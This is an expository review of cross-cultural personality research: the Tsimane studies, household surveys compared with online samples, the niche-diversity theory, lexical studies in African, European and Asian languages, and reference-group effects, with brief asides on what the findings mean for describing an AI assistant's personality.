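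Gurven and colleagues explain that even the most educated Tsimane still farm, hunt and share food much as their neighbors do, so the groups they compared led similar lives. The educated group also had little schooling. If the whole sample averaged 1.2 years and more than half had none, those with any schooling averaged only about three years. The comparison suggests that a few years in a village school do not produce the Big Five, but it cannot show what twelve years of school and a job in a city would do.

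A country is often too large a unit for judging whether the Big Five replicates, and Bolivia is a possible example. Schmitt and colleagues included 181 Bolivian college students, who answered in Spanish, and the scales met the usual standard of internal consistency in that sample. A developer who wanted to know whether "extraverted" names one coherent trait for Bolivian users could therefore get different answers from university students and Tsimane villagers.

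### Two dimensions instead of five

Gurven and colleagues propose that Tsimane personality varies mainly along two dimensions, prosociality and industriousness. Prosociality includes being talkative, outgoing, trusting and forgiving, which the Big Five divides between extraversion and agreeableness, and being original and ingenious, which it counts as openness. Industriousness includes being energetic, thorough, persevering and inventive, and a reliable worker. "Helpful and unselfish" belongs more to industriousness than to prosociality, which makes sense in a society where extended families share the work of producing food.

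The researchers connect the two dimensions to two ways of succeeding in Tsimane life. Hard workers feed their families, and husbands and wives judge each other largely on work. People who are outgoing, generous and trustworthy gain allies and influence in the wider village. According to UC Santa Barbara's *WEIRD Science*, Gurven later tested across countries the idea that traits separate into more groups in societies with more occupations and social circles.

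The items for each dimension correlate well with each other, with alphas of 0.88 for prosociality and 0.83 for industriousness in the analysis that left the number of factors open. The other evidence is mixed. Prosociality was stable over time, with a retest correlation of 0.74, higher than for any of the Big Five. But it looked rather different in the spouse ratings, because only four of the items that best defined it there were also central to it in the self-ratings. Industriousness was more consistent between the two, with seven of its eight main items in the spouse ratings also defining it in the self-ratings, but it was less stable, with a retest correlation of 0.36.

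The two dimensions were almost uncorrelated because the researchers used a form of factor analysis that keeps factors independent. The near-zero correlation is therefore not evidence that a hard-working Tsimane is no more likely than a lazy one to be sociable. The self-ratings could also support one factor instead of two. A common way to choose the number of factors is to stop when adding another would explain little more, and for the self-ratings that point came after the first factor.

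Both dimensions also depend on an American inventory. The Tsimane have words for people who brag and for people who react quickly and badly, but the inventory has no direct item for either. Gurven and colleagues call for tests with questionnaires built from Tsimane terms. Until someone runs those tests, the two dimensions are a reasonable description of how Tsimane people answered this inventory, but a less certain one of their personality.

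### One general factor

In *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?* (2018), van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues, including Gurven and von Rueden from the earlier study, took up the single-factor reading using the Tsimane self-ratings, spouse ratings and interviewer ratings. They looked for a general factor of personality, a single broad dimension that runs through all five traits. People high on it tend to be more extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, open and emotionally stable than others. Psychologists had already found such a factor in Western samples but disagreed about what it meant. Some think it reflects social effectiveness, or skill at getting along with people and achieving things among them, while others think it reflects how favorably people like to describe themselves.

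van der Linden and colleagues found the general factor among the Tsimane, along with correlations between the five traits that were significantly stronger than in industrial countries. People who scored high on it seemed more socially engaged to the interviewer, and self-ratings overlapped with spouse ratings. The team concluded that the general factor is a human universal and reflects social effectiveness.

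Tsimane participants' scores agreed with the scores their spouses gave them. This would not have happened if participants had misunderstood the questions or answered at random, so their answers evidently contain some information about real differences between people.

The finding of a general factor does not support the Big Five, because a general factor summarizes the correlations among the five scores and so assumes the division into five. The stronger those correlations are, the less reason there is to treat the traits as separate. If someone's extraversion score predicts their conscientiousness and openness fairly well, five scores add little information beyond one or two.

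Agreement between spouses also does not establish what the general factor is. The Tsimane often describe one another in broad terms as good or bad, so a husband and wife may only be agreeing on whether one of them is a good person. The interviewer's ratings are not fully independent either, because the same man heard all the answers. Social effectiveness remains a plausible interpretation, but a general reputation for being good would produce much the same results.

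### Other rural populations

The Tsimane's answers fit the model badly, and researchers who read questionnaires aloud to rural people with little schooling in Colombia and Kenya also found no robust support for five factors. Some newer African research, such as *Big six personality traits in the Africa Long Life Study* (Kura, Rentzsch and Thalmayer, 2025), uses a model with six traits instead.

It is harder to say which feature of these populations matters. The Tsimane differ from American students in age, language, literacy and livelihood. They also answered aloud to another Tsimane, while most students filled in an anonymous form. Any of these differences could change how answers group together, and comparing villagers with students cannot separate their effects. A better test would give the same spoken interview to villagers and to city dwellers who speak the same language.

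## Are the failures in the questionnaires or in the theory?

When the Big Five does not appear in a population, the people there may have differently organized personalities, or the questionnaire may have measured them badly. In the largest study of the problem, the five factors appeared much more clearly among people who answered online than among people in household surveys in the same countries, which suggests that the questionnaires are at fault. A rival theory is that personality itself has fewer dimensions in societies with fewer social roles.

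### Household surveys and a website

Laajaj and colleagues gathered 29 surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries. Interviewers collected most of the data, though some respondents filled in the form themselves. Fourteen of the surveys came from the World Bank's STEP program, which studies skills and work, mainly among city dwellers. The others covered groups such as farmers, entrepreneurs, civil servants and adolescents.

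For comparison, the researchers used data from 198,356 people from the 14 STEP countries who had filled in the Big Five Inventory on a website that gave them their results immediately. Most of the analyses used the 15 items from the STEP surveys, three for each trait. The researchers compared the factors with those of 642 American adults.

Average congruence with the American factors was 0.73 in the surveys and 0.90 online. All 15 items were most strongly associated with their intended traits in only two of the 23 survey datasets that contained them, but in 10 of the 14 countries online. In a typical survey, about four items fit a different trait better. The table shows six of the countries.

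| Country | Congruence, interviews | Congruence, online | Misplaced items, interviews | Misplaced items, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 0.68 | 0.97 | 6 | 0 |
| Vietnam | 0.69 | 0.98 | 3 | 0 |
| Colombia | 0.72 | 0.97 | 4 | 0 |
| Philippines | 0.59 | 0.85 | 7 | 1 |
| Bolivia | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Sri Lanka | 0.71 | 0.64 | 4 | 5 |

Sri Lanka is the exception, since its online answers matched the American pattern slightly less well than its interview answers did. In Bolivia, the items grouped correctly even in interviews, so the five factors can still appear when the questions are asked aloud.

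Laajaj and colleagues concluded that cultural differences were unlikely to be the main cause of the poor survey results, because the website's users came from the same countries. Two of them wrote in the World Bank's *The hunt for the elusive Big Five* that the model "may well be universal" but is hard to uncover with surveys outside the places where it was developed.

The income results also suggest bad measurement. Conscientiousness, which failed to predict income in most of the countries, had the most misplaced items of any trait. Emotional stability had the fewest problems and predicted income fairly consistently. Openness fits this explanation less well, because it also predicted income even though many of its items were misplaced.

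### Interviewers and education

Interviewers can influence answers by seeming pleased with some of them or by deciding where a vague reply belongs on the scale. Laajaj and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in trait scores depended on who had asked the questions. The average was 5.3%, but it reached 25% in some regions. Part of this could come from real differences between respondents, since interviewers often work in different places. In Kenya and Colombia, however, the researchers assigned interviewers at random, and the interviewer still explained 9% and 3% of the variation, respectively. These effects are large enough to make the factors harder to distinguish but probably too small to account for the whole gap.

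Education doesn't seem to explain the low congruence. Only 25% of the STEP respondents had been to college, compared with 81% of the website's users, but when the researchers kept only the 9,747 STEP respondents with some college education, congruence stayed at 0.73 and none of the other measures improved. Keeping only people with white-collar jobs made little difference either.

Reading ability may matter more than years of schooling. In nine countries where STEP included a full literacy test, regions with higher scores had clearer factors. Average congruence was about 0.5 in the regions with the lowest scores and 0.7 in those with the highest. But even 0.7 is a poor match. The relationship was also no longer significant after the researchers accounted for average differences between countries, so something else about those countries could have caused it.

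The researchers also tested whether the interview itself affected the answers. They randomly chose about 40% of 330 Colombian farmers who had finished primary school to answer 22 items in an interview, while the rest answered the same items on paper. The paper answers were better on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With roughly 130 farmers in one group and 200 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even on paper, the farmers' answers were worse than those from the website.

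Laajaj and colleagues think that several causes together explain the gap. In a German experiment they cite, the five factors appeared whether people spoke to an interviewer or filled in a form, so interviews may do more harm where people have less schooling. Motivation may be another cause. Someone who looks for a personality test online probably wants an accurate result, while a farmer asked to rate their own imagination during a household survey has less reason to think hard about the answer.

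### Is culture ruled out?

The website comparison is weaker evidence against a cultural explanation than it appears. The site offered the questionnaire only in English, Spanish, German and Dutch, so a Vietnamese or Armenian visitor had to know one of those languages well enough to take a personality test for fun. Young, educated people who do this may have more in common with American students than with many of their neighbors, and they may have picked up Western ideas about which traits go together. They therefore differ from household survey respondents in the same country in culture as well as in how they were tested.

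Laajaj and colleagues reply that the gap was just as large where the survey and the website used the same language, as in Colombia. They add that the five factors were no clearer among the college-educated people in the STEP surveys, as they should have been if Western-style education produced them. It is therefore unlikely that language or education fully explains the gap, but people who seek out a personality test still differ from people who agree to a survey. A better test would give the website's questionnaire to a random half of the people in a household survey.

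The correlations between items also suggest that careless answers don't fully explain the failures. In the STEP surveys, items for the same trait correlated at 0.26 on average, and items for different traits at 0.09. The averages were 0.32 and 0.09 online, and 0.45 and 0.10 in the American sample.

Random error, such as misheard questions, weakens both kinds of correlation in the same proportion. Dividing the correlation across traits by the correlation within them therefore gives a rough estimate of how strongly the traits themselves correlate, without the random error:

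$$\text{correlation between traits} \approx \frac{\text{average correlation across traits}}{\text{average correlation within traits}}$$

The overlap between traits is about 0.35 in the STEP surveys, 0.28 online and 0.22 in the United States, and random error can't explain why it is higher in the surveys. People may be describing themselves flatteringly, which Laajaj and colleagues had no way to measure, or sociable people in these populations may really be more likely to be hard-working, kind and calm.

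### Personality and the number of social roles

*What Explains Personality Covariation?* (Lukaszewski, Gurven and colleagues, 2017) argues that the overlap between traits is at least partly real and depends on how many niches, or ways of making a living and gaining respect, a society offers. If the only route to high status requires both making friends and being well organized, ambitious people will develop both habits, and the two traits will correlate.

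A large economy has more kinds of roles. One of their examples is the insurance claims adjuster, which may suit someone reserved, disagreeable and very conscientious. A nightclub promoter needs to be outgoing and agreeable, but doesn't need to be organized. In a society with thousands of such roles, knowing that someone is sociable tells you little about whether they are conscientious. Gurven, quoted by UC Santa Barbara, compares such a society to a stereo with a five-band equalizer, and a society with few roles to a stereo with only a volume control.

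Smaldino, Lukaszewski and colleagues (2019), in *Niche Diversity Can Explain Cross-Cultural Differences in Personality Structure*, turned the argument into a computer simulation. It works as follows:

1. Each of 1,000 simulated people gets a random value between 0 and 1 on every trait.
2. The society has a fixed number of niches. Each niche has a randomly chosen ideal value for every trait and room for an equal share of the people.
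3. Each person joins the niche whose ideals are closest to their own traits, if it still has room.
4. The niche then changes the person. Each trait moves part of the way towards the niche's ideal value.

If *t* is a person's starting value on a trait and *τ* is the niche's ideal, the last step is

$$t_{\text{new}} = t + p\,(\tau - t)$$

where *p*, which the researchers call plasticity, is the fraction of the distance that the trait moves. If *p* is 0.8, a person who starts at 0.5 on sociability and joins a niche with an ideal of 0.9 ends up at 0.82.

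Suppose a society has two niches, one that rewards people for being sociable and hard-working and one that suits people who are neither. When *p* is high, most people become high on both traits or low on both, so the traits correlate strongly. With any two niches, people move towards one of two points, and two points lie on a line, so one factor captures most of the differences between people. Three niches allow two dimensions, four allow three, and so on.

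The simulations followed this pattern. As the number of niches rose from two to 100, correlations between traits fell and more factors appeared. Letting people join niches at random did not change the main result.

The model simplifies by giving each person one niche for life, while real people hold several roles and change them. But some evidence suggests that roles and personalities do come to match. Smaldino and colleagues cite a German study in which people earned more when their personalities fitted the demands of their jobs. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) describes research in which people in the same occupation became more alike because certain people chose the work, others left it, and those who stayed adapted to it.

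The model can explain why a society has more or fewer personality dimensions, but not which traits belong to each one. For example, it doesn't explain why talkative people also tend to be assertive. Nor does it predict that the number of dimensions should settle at five, and Smaldino and colleagues leave open whether even more complex societies would have more.

Another problem is that the model's ideals are random, so it should produce negative correlations between traits about as often as positive ones, but real questionnaires rarely do. Lukaszewski and colleagues scored neuroticism as emotional stability and examined 550 correlations between Big Five scores, 10 in each of 55 countries. None was significantly negative. Perhaps real niches tend to reward all the admired traits together, but people describing themselves favorably would produce the same result in any society.

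### Tests across countries

Lukaszewski and colleagues tested the theory using data from 55 of the 56 nations described earlier. They estimated each country's social complexity from the share of people living in cities, the variety of its exports, and the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. They then calculated how much of the variation in one Big Five score overlapped with the variation in another. The average overlap ranged from 1% to 21% across countries and tended to be lower in more complex countries, with a correlation of −0.53. The Tsimane, who were not part of this analysis, had an overlap of 29%.

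The relationship remained when the researchers adjusted for literacy, acquiescence, sample size and other possible distortions. But the complexity index includes education and correlated at 0.79 with national literacy. Countries with many kinds of work also have many people who are used to written tests, so a statistical adjustment can only partly separate the two.

The samples from the least complex countries were mostly undergraduates. Lukaszewski and colleagues think this made the effect harder to find, since students everywhere lead fairly similar lives. But if their lives are so similar, niches may not have caused the effect.

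The questionnaire also failed the weakest test of measurement invariance, so even the basic pattern of answers within each scale differed between countries. A critique titled *Measurement Invariance and the Socioecological Complexity Hypothesis* concludes that the analysis cannot distinguish this theory from competing ones. The criticism is fair because, although the theory predicts the correlation, poor measurement in poorer countries would also produce it.

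Durkee, Lukaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *Niche Diversity Predicts Personality Structure Across 115 Nations*, ran a stronger test with 685,089 people who had taken a 50-item questionnaire online. Everyone answered in English, so translation could not affect the results. They also used a statistical method that reduces the effect of items working differently across countries, although many differences remained.

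Traits again overlapped less in countries with more niches. The five scores amounted to an average of 4.47 separate dimensions, where 5 would mean no overlap. A country one standard deviation higher on the niche index had about 0.13 more dimensions, so two countries four standard deviations apart would differ by only about half a dimension. The relationship held in the 42 countries where English is an official language, and after adjustments for English proficiency, acquiescence, homicide and mortality.

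One prediction failed. In the simulation, people's scores on each trait are more spread out when there are more niches. Smaldino and colleagues found this pattern in the 55-country data, but Durkee and colleagues found no reliable link in the larger sample.

This matters because Smaldino and colleagues had used the spread of scores to argue against another explanation, that societies have similar numbers of niches but some have stricter norms that shape people more strongly. They also argued that stricter norms would not reduce the number of factors. Durkee and colleagues' measure of dimensions can't settle whether they would, because it falls whenever the traits correlate more strongly, whatever the reason. Stricter norms therefore remain a possible explanation.

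### Evidence that could decide the question

The niche theory has trouble explaining the gap between the surveys and the website, because both groups lived in the same countries and most STEP respondents lived in cities with many kinds of work. Poor measurement probably explains much of that gap. It may also explain more of the Tsimane result than the earlier comparison with students suggested. In six surveys where Laajaj and colleagues had answers to the full 44-item inventory, the average congruence with the American factors was 0.67, not far above the Tsimane figure of 0.62. Evidently, a match that poor can also occur among people who don't live by foraging and farming.

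The two explanations can both be partly true, but they make different predictions about evidence that researchers could collect.

| New evidence | If questionnaires are the main problem | If a lack of niches is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers answer clear, carefully tested questions in private | The five factors appear | The traits still overlap |
| Observers record what villagers do over several months | Behavior separates into five groups | Behavior overlaps as much as the answers do |
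| Schooling improves but nearly everyone still farms | The factors become clearer | Little changes |
| New kinds of work arrive but schooling stays the same | Little changes | The traits begin to separate |

The most useful studies would follow the same communities for years, as Smaldino and colleagues call for. Researchers would also need to directly count the roles open to people, because exports and city populations are only rough substitutes.

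### Which results apply to chatbot users?

Like the website's visitors, chatbot users are online, mostly literate, and answer without an interviewer. If they filled in a Big Five questionnaire, many of them would probably produce five recognizable factors, even in countries where household surveys do not. The small differences that Durkee and colleagues found between countries support this, although their analysis assumed five factors.

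But neither study recruited chatbot users. Their participants chose to take a personality test and answered in one of a few European languages, whereas someone may use a chatbot in Vietnamese for homework or a job application, with no interest in personality. The household surveys may be a better guide to users with less schooling. Even among people who are online, the items may not group as expected. Five of the 15 grouped with the wrong trait among the Sri Lankan volunteers. A company that surveys its users' personalities in Sri Lanka should check how the items group before it relies on the scores.

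## What trait structures emerge from local languages?

When researchers start from a language's own words for describing people, they often find trait structures that differ from the Big Five. Two very broad factors recur in most of the languages they have compared: restraining oneself for the sake of others, and being bold and active. Researchers disagree about how many more factors recur. Local studies also find qualities, such as honesty, discretion and harmony with others, that have no dimension of their own in the Big Five.

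### From a dictionary to factors

Thalmayer, Job and colleagues (2020), in *ǂŪsigu*, carried out a lexical study in Khoekhoegowab, a click language of Namibia. The study's title is the Khoekhoegowab word for personality and character. The work had four steps:

1. The researchers took from a dictionary every term that could describe a difference between people, about 2,600 in all.
2. Five native speakers with psychology degrees rated how relevant the words were to personality, and twelve native speakers rated how often they heard them. The researchers kept 285 common and relevant words.
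3. Fifteen teachers of the language interviewed 622 people. Each participant thought of someone they knew well and said how well each word fitted that person.
4. The researchers ran a factor analysis on the 502 usable interviews.

One of the 11 factors they found, which they called intrusive gossip, groups words for spreading scandal, being nosy and talking people down, and contrasts them with words for goodness, dignity and wisdom. A translated Big Five Inventory could not have produced this factor because none of its 44 items mentions gossip. Translated questionnaires can also be unreliable for the traits they do cover. Kura and colleagues cite a study in which a translated six-trait inventory had Cronbach's alphas between 0.26 and 0.53 among Khoekhoegowab speakers.

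Lexical studies also have a translation problem, because researchers must translate the local words into English to interpret the factors. The only modern Khoekhoegowab dictionary translates *supudana* as "bright, quick to grasp". When Thalmayer and colleagues asked speakers about the word, some agreed with that definition, but others used it for someone gullible. The team asked 23 people about 26 puzzling words and revised most of the definitions.

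The number of factors also depends on when the analyst stops extracting them. Thalmayer's team looked for the largest number they could interpret. *Personality Structure in East and West Africa* (Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues, 2019) reports that a similar search found 20 factors in Goldberg's English adjectives, the data behind much of the evidence for the Big Five. So the 11 Namibian factors are not evidence that Khoekhoegowab speakers see more dimensions in people than English speakers do. A fair comparison requires extracting the same number of factors in each language and checking whether they match.

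### Six factors, three or two?

The Big Five replicates only partly, even within Europe. *Cross-Culturally Recurrent Personality Factors* (2005) summarizes an earlier comparison of six European lexical studies. Conscientiousness replicated well, but extraversion and agreeableness often split into two factors each, and emotional stability and intellect often failed to form coherent factors.

Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues proposed six factors in 2004, after comparing studies in Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish. Their model is called HEXACO, after honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion (the X), agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The words that mark honesty-humility include "sincere", "just" and "loyal" at one end and "greedy", "sly" and "boastful" at the other. HEXACO also defines some of the other traits differently from the Big Five.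 Its agreeableness, for example, is mainly about being even-tempered, while many Big Five measures emphasize warmth and sympathy. Researchers often call HEXACO and closely related models the Big Six.

Six of those seven languages are European. *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* (Saucier, 2009) compared a more varied set, including Chinese, Filipino, Hebrew and Turkish, and also found support for six factors.

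Other researchers think six is too many. De Raad, Barelds and colleagues (2010) compared 14 sets of trait words from 12 languages in *Only three factors of personality description are fully replicable across languages*. They extracted one to six factors from each set and rotated the resulting structures towards each other in all 91 pairs of sets. They found that, on average, solutions with three factors matched across languages and solutions with more did not.

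De Raad, Barelds and colleagues later merged data on 7,104 people and 1,993 trait terms in *Towards a Pan-cultural Personality Structure*. They found three factors: dynamism (being active and outgoing), affiliation (being kind and caring) and order (being organized and capable). The data came from ten European languages and Filipino, so "pan-cultural" overstates the range of cultures covered.

Ashton and Lee disputed the 2010 result, and De Raad's group defended it in *Only three personality factors are fully replicable across languages* (2010). Comparing two languages is difficult partly because the comparison can only use words they share. Saucier notes that in an earlier comparison of 13 lexical studies, only about 30% of the words in one study typically had a counterpart in another. A real factor could fail to match because most of its words had no counterpart, and two quite different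 structures could look alike because the comparison left out the words most specific to each language.

In *A Basic Bivariate Structure of Personality Attributes Evident Across Nine Languages*, Saucier, Thalmayer and colleagues concluded instead from De Raad's 2010 figures that no structure matched really well across pairs of languages, and that none matched better than two factors. Their own 2014 study used Chinese, Filipino, Greek, Hungarian, Korean, Polish, Turkish and two African languages, Maa and Supyire-Senufo. They extracted two factors in each language, took the 50 words that best marked each factor, and looked for recurring English translations.

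Twenty English words appeared in at least five of the nine languages, and 17 of those always belonged to the same factor:

| Factor | Words at the high end | Words at the low end |
|---|---|---|
| Social self-regulation | Honest, kind, generous, gentle, good, obedient, respectful, diligent, responsible | Selfish |
| Dynamism | Active, brave, bold, lively | Timid, weak, shy |

The consistency is impressive for languages from eight families, but the factors are loosely defined. In Maa, the strongest words for dynamism included terms for wealth, health and courage at one end and illness, poverty and bewitchment at the other. Maa and Hungarian speakers may both distinguish strong people from weak ones but mean rather different things by "strong".

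Two factors may also replicate partly because people tend to describe anyone they like with all the good words. When researchers extract only one factor, it separates good people from bad ones. This factor matched closely in Khoekhoegowab, with a correlation of 0.93. In a review of lexical studies in 16 languages, Saucier found that structures with one or two factors replicate most easily but larger ones probably predict more. A developer faces a similar trade-off, since "considerate" and "lively" may be widely understood but leave most of an assistant's manner unspecified.

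### Three African languages

The African studies are a harder and more useful test because researchers recruited ordinary adults instead of students and interviewed them aloud. Besides the Namibian study, Thalmayer and colleagues interviewed 166 speakers of Maa, the language of the Maasai herders of Kenya and Tanzania, and 115 speakers of Supyire-Senufo, which farmers speak in Mali. Most participants described two people, one they admired and one they thought less of.

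The researchers then scored each established model with local words that matched its usual vocabulary and correlated these scores with the same number of local factors. They counted an average correlation of 0.70 as a successful match. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Maa | Supyire-Senufo | Khoekhoegowab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Three factors (De Raad) | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
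| Big Five | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Big Six | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Neither the Big Five nor the Big Six matched the local factors well in any of the three languages. For Khoekhoegowab, Thalmayer and colleagues also rotated the local factors towards each model, which makes a match easier. Congruence rose to 0.96 for the two-factor model and 0.85 for the three-factor model, but stayed below 0.80 for both the Big Five and the Big Six.

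Some of this failure may come from short scales, which produce weaker correlations. In Khoekhoegowab, the researchers found only five words to measure Big Six extraversion and six to measure openness. But the scales were short because the common vocabulary contained so few relevant words. In Maa and Supyire, they found no frequently used terms for creativity, introspection or conventionality. Words related to openness were mostly about intelligence.

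The local factors often fit how people live. Supyire has many words for laziness, and diligence versus laziness forms its own factor, as one might expect among people who grow their own food. In Maa, one small factor contrasts powerful people who take advantage of others with the young and powerless. A Maasai member of the research team linked it to the great power that elders hold.

The Maa results need the most caution. Participants had six possible answers, but 98% of their answers were yes or no. The first factor, virtue, accounted for 70% of the variation. Asking people to describe one admired and one less admired person was bound to enlarge this factor, but it still accounted for 54% of the variation among the less admired people alone. Thalmayer and colleagues suggest that Maasai use these words largely to teach and enforce a shared idea of good character. Unfamiliarity with rating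 scales could also have contributed, but Supyire speakers were just as unfamiliar with them and used the full range of answers.

### Which of the six traits travel best?

Researchers now ask which parts of a personality model work in several places, where they once asked whether the whole model was universal. Kura and colleagues started with 78 English words that had recurred in the studies behind HEXACO, and local colleagues removed those that young people might not know. In Kenya, Namibia and South Africa, 1,746 people aged about 18 then rated how well each remaining word described them. The researchers used a computer to search for short combinations of words that worked in all three countries, and the final scales used 27 words.

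Honesty, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness reached metric invariance, which is enough to compare their links with health and other outcomes. Emotionality reached it only after the team revised the scale, and extraversion never did. People who called themselves sociable and talkative also tended to call themselves passive, which normally indicates low extraversion. The team guesses that extraversion is a more specifically Western idea, perhaps because it matters most where people often meet strangers.

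This study is encouraging, but it does not show that six traits emerge naturally in these countries, because the researchers tested each trait separately and chose words partly for how well they fitted together. Even so, most of the scales were not very reliable. Whether openness succeeded also depends on what the word covers. Its five items were "clever", "creative", "gifted", "intelligent" and "sharp", so the scale measures how bright people think they are much more than their interest in art or unfamiliar ideas.

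### Inventories built in China and South Africa

A lexical study shows how people use words, but psychologists need a questionnaire to assess job applicants or patients. Researchers in China and South Africa built questionnaires from local material and also drew on existing psychology.

Fanny Cheung and colleagues developed the Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory in Hong Kong and mainland China in the 1990s. They gathered descriptions of people from novels, proverbs and interviews, as well as from earlier research. Alongside familiar traits such as responsibility and leadership, the inventory has scales for these qualities:

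- **Harmony:** keeping the peace and avoiding conflict with others.
- **Face:** concern for one's standing in the eyes of others.
- ***Ren qing*:** giving and returning favors as a relationship requires.

Qualities of this kind led the team to propose a factor called interpersonal relatedness. It is about maintaining relationships properly, which a person can do without being especially warm. For example, someone might return every favor out of duty rather than warmth, and a very kind person might forget to return one.

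The South African Personality Inventory began with interviews in all 11 of the country's official spoken languages. Researchers asked people to describe others freely, sorted the descriptions into groups, and wrote short phrases to measure them. They chose phrases that would translate easily, which a lexical study of single words doesn't have to do. Velichko Fetvadjiev and colleagues published the resulting structure in 2015. It has six factors, and two of them concern relations with other people:

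| Factor | Some of its facets |
|---|---|
| Positive social-relational | Empathy, integrity, warm-heartedness, facilitating (guiding and encouraging others) |
| Negative social-relational | Arrogance, deceitfulness, conflict-seeking, hostility |

The other four are conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. Thalmayer and colleagues note that extraversion and openness are comparatively weak in this inventory and suspect that its developers might not have included them without the example of the Big Five. In neighboring Namibia, the South African model had an average match of 0.37, no better than the imported models. An inventory can therefore suit the country where researchers built it but not the wider region.

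### Can the Big Five absorb the extra factors?

Supporters of the Big Five have two main replies to these findings. One is that single words don't cover every trait. Robert McCrae, a developer of the NEO PI-R, argued in 1990 that even English has no adjective for someone who is sensitive to art and beauty, although such people exist. If so, failing to find openness in a dictionary study is weak evidence that people don't differ in it.

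The Namibian interviews support this reply. Thalmayer and colleagues used a local word meaning "open to others" to ask people whether they knew someone especially extraverted. In 14 of 17 interviews, people described someone friendly, talkative or fond of company. Some also mentioned warmth, jokes and speaking up when something is wrong. When asked about creative people, interviewees described a man who makes animals out of old newspapers and another who can repair a tractor engine though he never went to school. Thalmayer and colleagues also cite research on Arabic speakers in the Levant in which openness appeared in free descriptions of people but not in the dictionary data.

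Khoekhoegowab speakers evidently recognize these traits, though they don't often use single words for them. The interviews don't show that the traits form separate factors there, because people were giving examples of qualities the researchers had named. The reply also doesn't explain the extra factors. If single words miss some traits, a model built from English words could have missed some too.

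The other reply is that the five factors already include the added ones. The NEO PI-R, for instance, includes straightforwardness and modesty as facets of agreeableness, so honesty-humility might be part of agreeableness under a new name. This is partly right. Among the 416 American adults whom Saucier and colleagues studied, scales for honesty and agreeableness both correlated with social self-regulation, so they do share a broader source.

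Sharing a source is not the same as being interchangeable, though, and several results suggest that the five miss something:

- In Khoekhoegowab, the Big Five scales accounted for 28% of the variation in the local factors and the Big Six scales for 35%. Having six scales doesn't fully explain the gain, because the six South African scales accounted for only 30%.
- In Supyire, the Big Six scale for honesty correlated at 0.89 with a local factor, while the best matches for the Big Five were about 0.60. Since honesty is close to the center of any good-versus-bad factor, this is weaker evidence than it looks.
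- Fetvadjiev and colleagues found that the two South African social factors stayed distinct when they analyzed them together with a Big Five questionnaire. All five traits combined correlated at 0.64 with the positive factor and 0.51 with the negative one.
- Cheung and colleagues analyzed the Chinese inventory together with the NEO PI-R in 2001. Interpersonal relatedness formed a factor that the NEO PI-R did not cover, and openness formed one that the Chinese inventory did not cover.

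The South African correlations are the most informative. Squaring them shows that the Big Five can predict about 41% of the variation in the positive factor and about 26% in the negative one. Some of the rest is measurement error, but probably not all. The Big Five can therefore partly represent the added factors, but only by averaging them with other traits. If honesty is scored as one facet of agreeableness, someone who is kind but dishonest can get the same agreeableness score as someone who is honest but blunt.

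### Qualities that a Big Five profile leaves out

Because of that averaging, a developer who describes an assistant with five scores has no separate score for some qualities that matter to people in the studies above.

| Quality | Where it appears | What the five scores leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | Honesty-humility in HEXACO | A highly agreeable assistant could be sincere or could flatter |
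| Modesty | Honesty-humility; Khoekhoegowab factors for pride and vanity | A confident assistant could admit its limits or boast |
| Discretion | Khoekhoegowab gossip factor | Extraversion affects how much an assistant talks, but not whether it repeats what someone told it about a colleague |
| Keeping harmony | Chinese inventory | A kind assistant could smooth over a family quarrel or bring it into the open |
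| Protecting face | Chinese inventory | Two equally polite assistants could differ in whether they point out a mistake in front of others |
| Reciprocity | *Ren qing* in the Chinese inventory | A conscientious assistant drafting a refusal might overlook that the user owes the other person a favor |
| Guiding others | Facilitating in the South African inventory | A warm tutor could encourage a student to try again or simply give the answer |

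Switching to the Big Six would give the developer a single additional setting that combines honesty and modesty. Using all 30 facets of the NEO PI-R would separate them, but none of those facets covers face or returning favors. A plain instruction such as "do not correct the user in front of other people" is clearer than any trait score, and local speakers can say whether it describes the tact they had in mind.

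## Can trait scores be compared between countries?

Average trait scores are hard to compare between countries, even where the five factors appear. Two people with the same score may behave differently because they compared themselves with different groups of people, or because one of them chooses the ends of the scale more readily. Psychologists disagree about how much each of these matters. An instruction such as "be highly agreeable" has a similar problem, since it means being more agreeable than some group of people but doesn't specify the group.

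### Punctuality in two towns

Suppose people in town A are on time for 95% of their appointments on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. In town B the average is 70%, with a standard deviation of 10. A questionnaire asks everyone to rate their own punctuality from 1 to 5. If people compare themselves only with others in their town, their answers might follow this rule:

$$\text{rating} = 3 + \frac{\text{own punctuality} - \text{local average}}{\text{local standard deviation}}$$

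Someone in country A who is on time 92% of the time is one standard deviation below that country's average and answers 2. Someone in country B who is on time 80% of the time is one standard deviation above that country's average and answers 4. The person in B is late more than twice as often but gets the higher score.

Psychologists call this distortion the reference-group effect. It does little harm within one town, where the ratings still rank people correctly. But the average rating is 3 in both towns, so a gap of 25 percentage points disappears. Real people probably also think about how often they have missed a train, so the effect is more likely to shrink a difference than to erase it.

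### Evidence from Canada and Japan

Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) named the effect in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* Scholars often describe Japanese people as less independent than North Americans and more interdependent, meaning more concerned with harmony and obligations to others. Fourteen specialists on Japan largely agreed when given a questionnaire on the two qualities. But when the researchers reviewed 76 comparisons of East Asian and North American self-ratings, only 42 went in the expected direction, about what chance would produce.

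The researchers then gave the questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Everyone answered it three times: in its ordinary form, "compared to most Japanese", and "compared to most North Americans". The ordinary form gave only weak support for the expected result, that the Canadians would be more independent and the Japanese more interdependent. Both differences were clear when people compared themselves with the other country.

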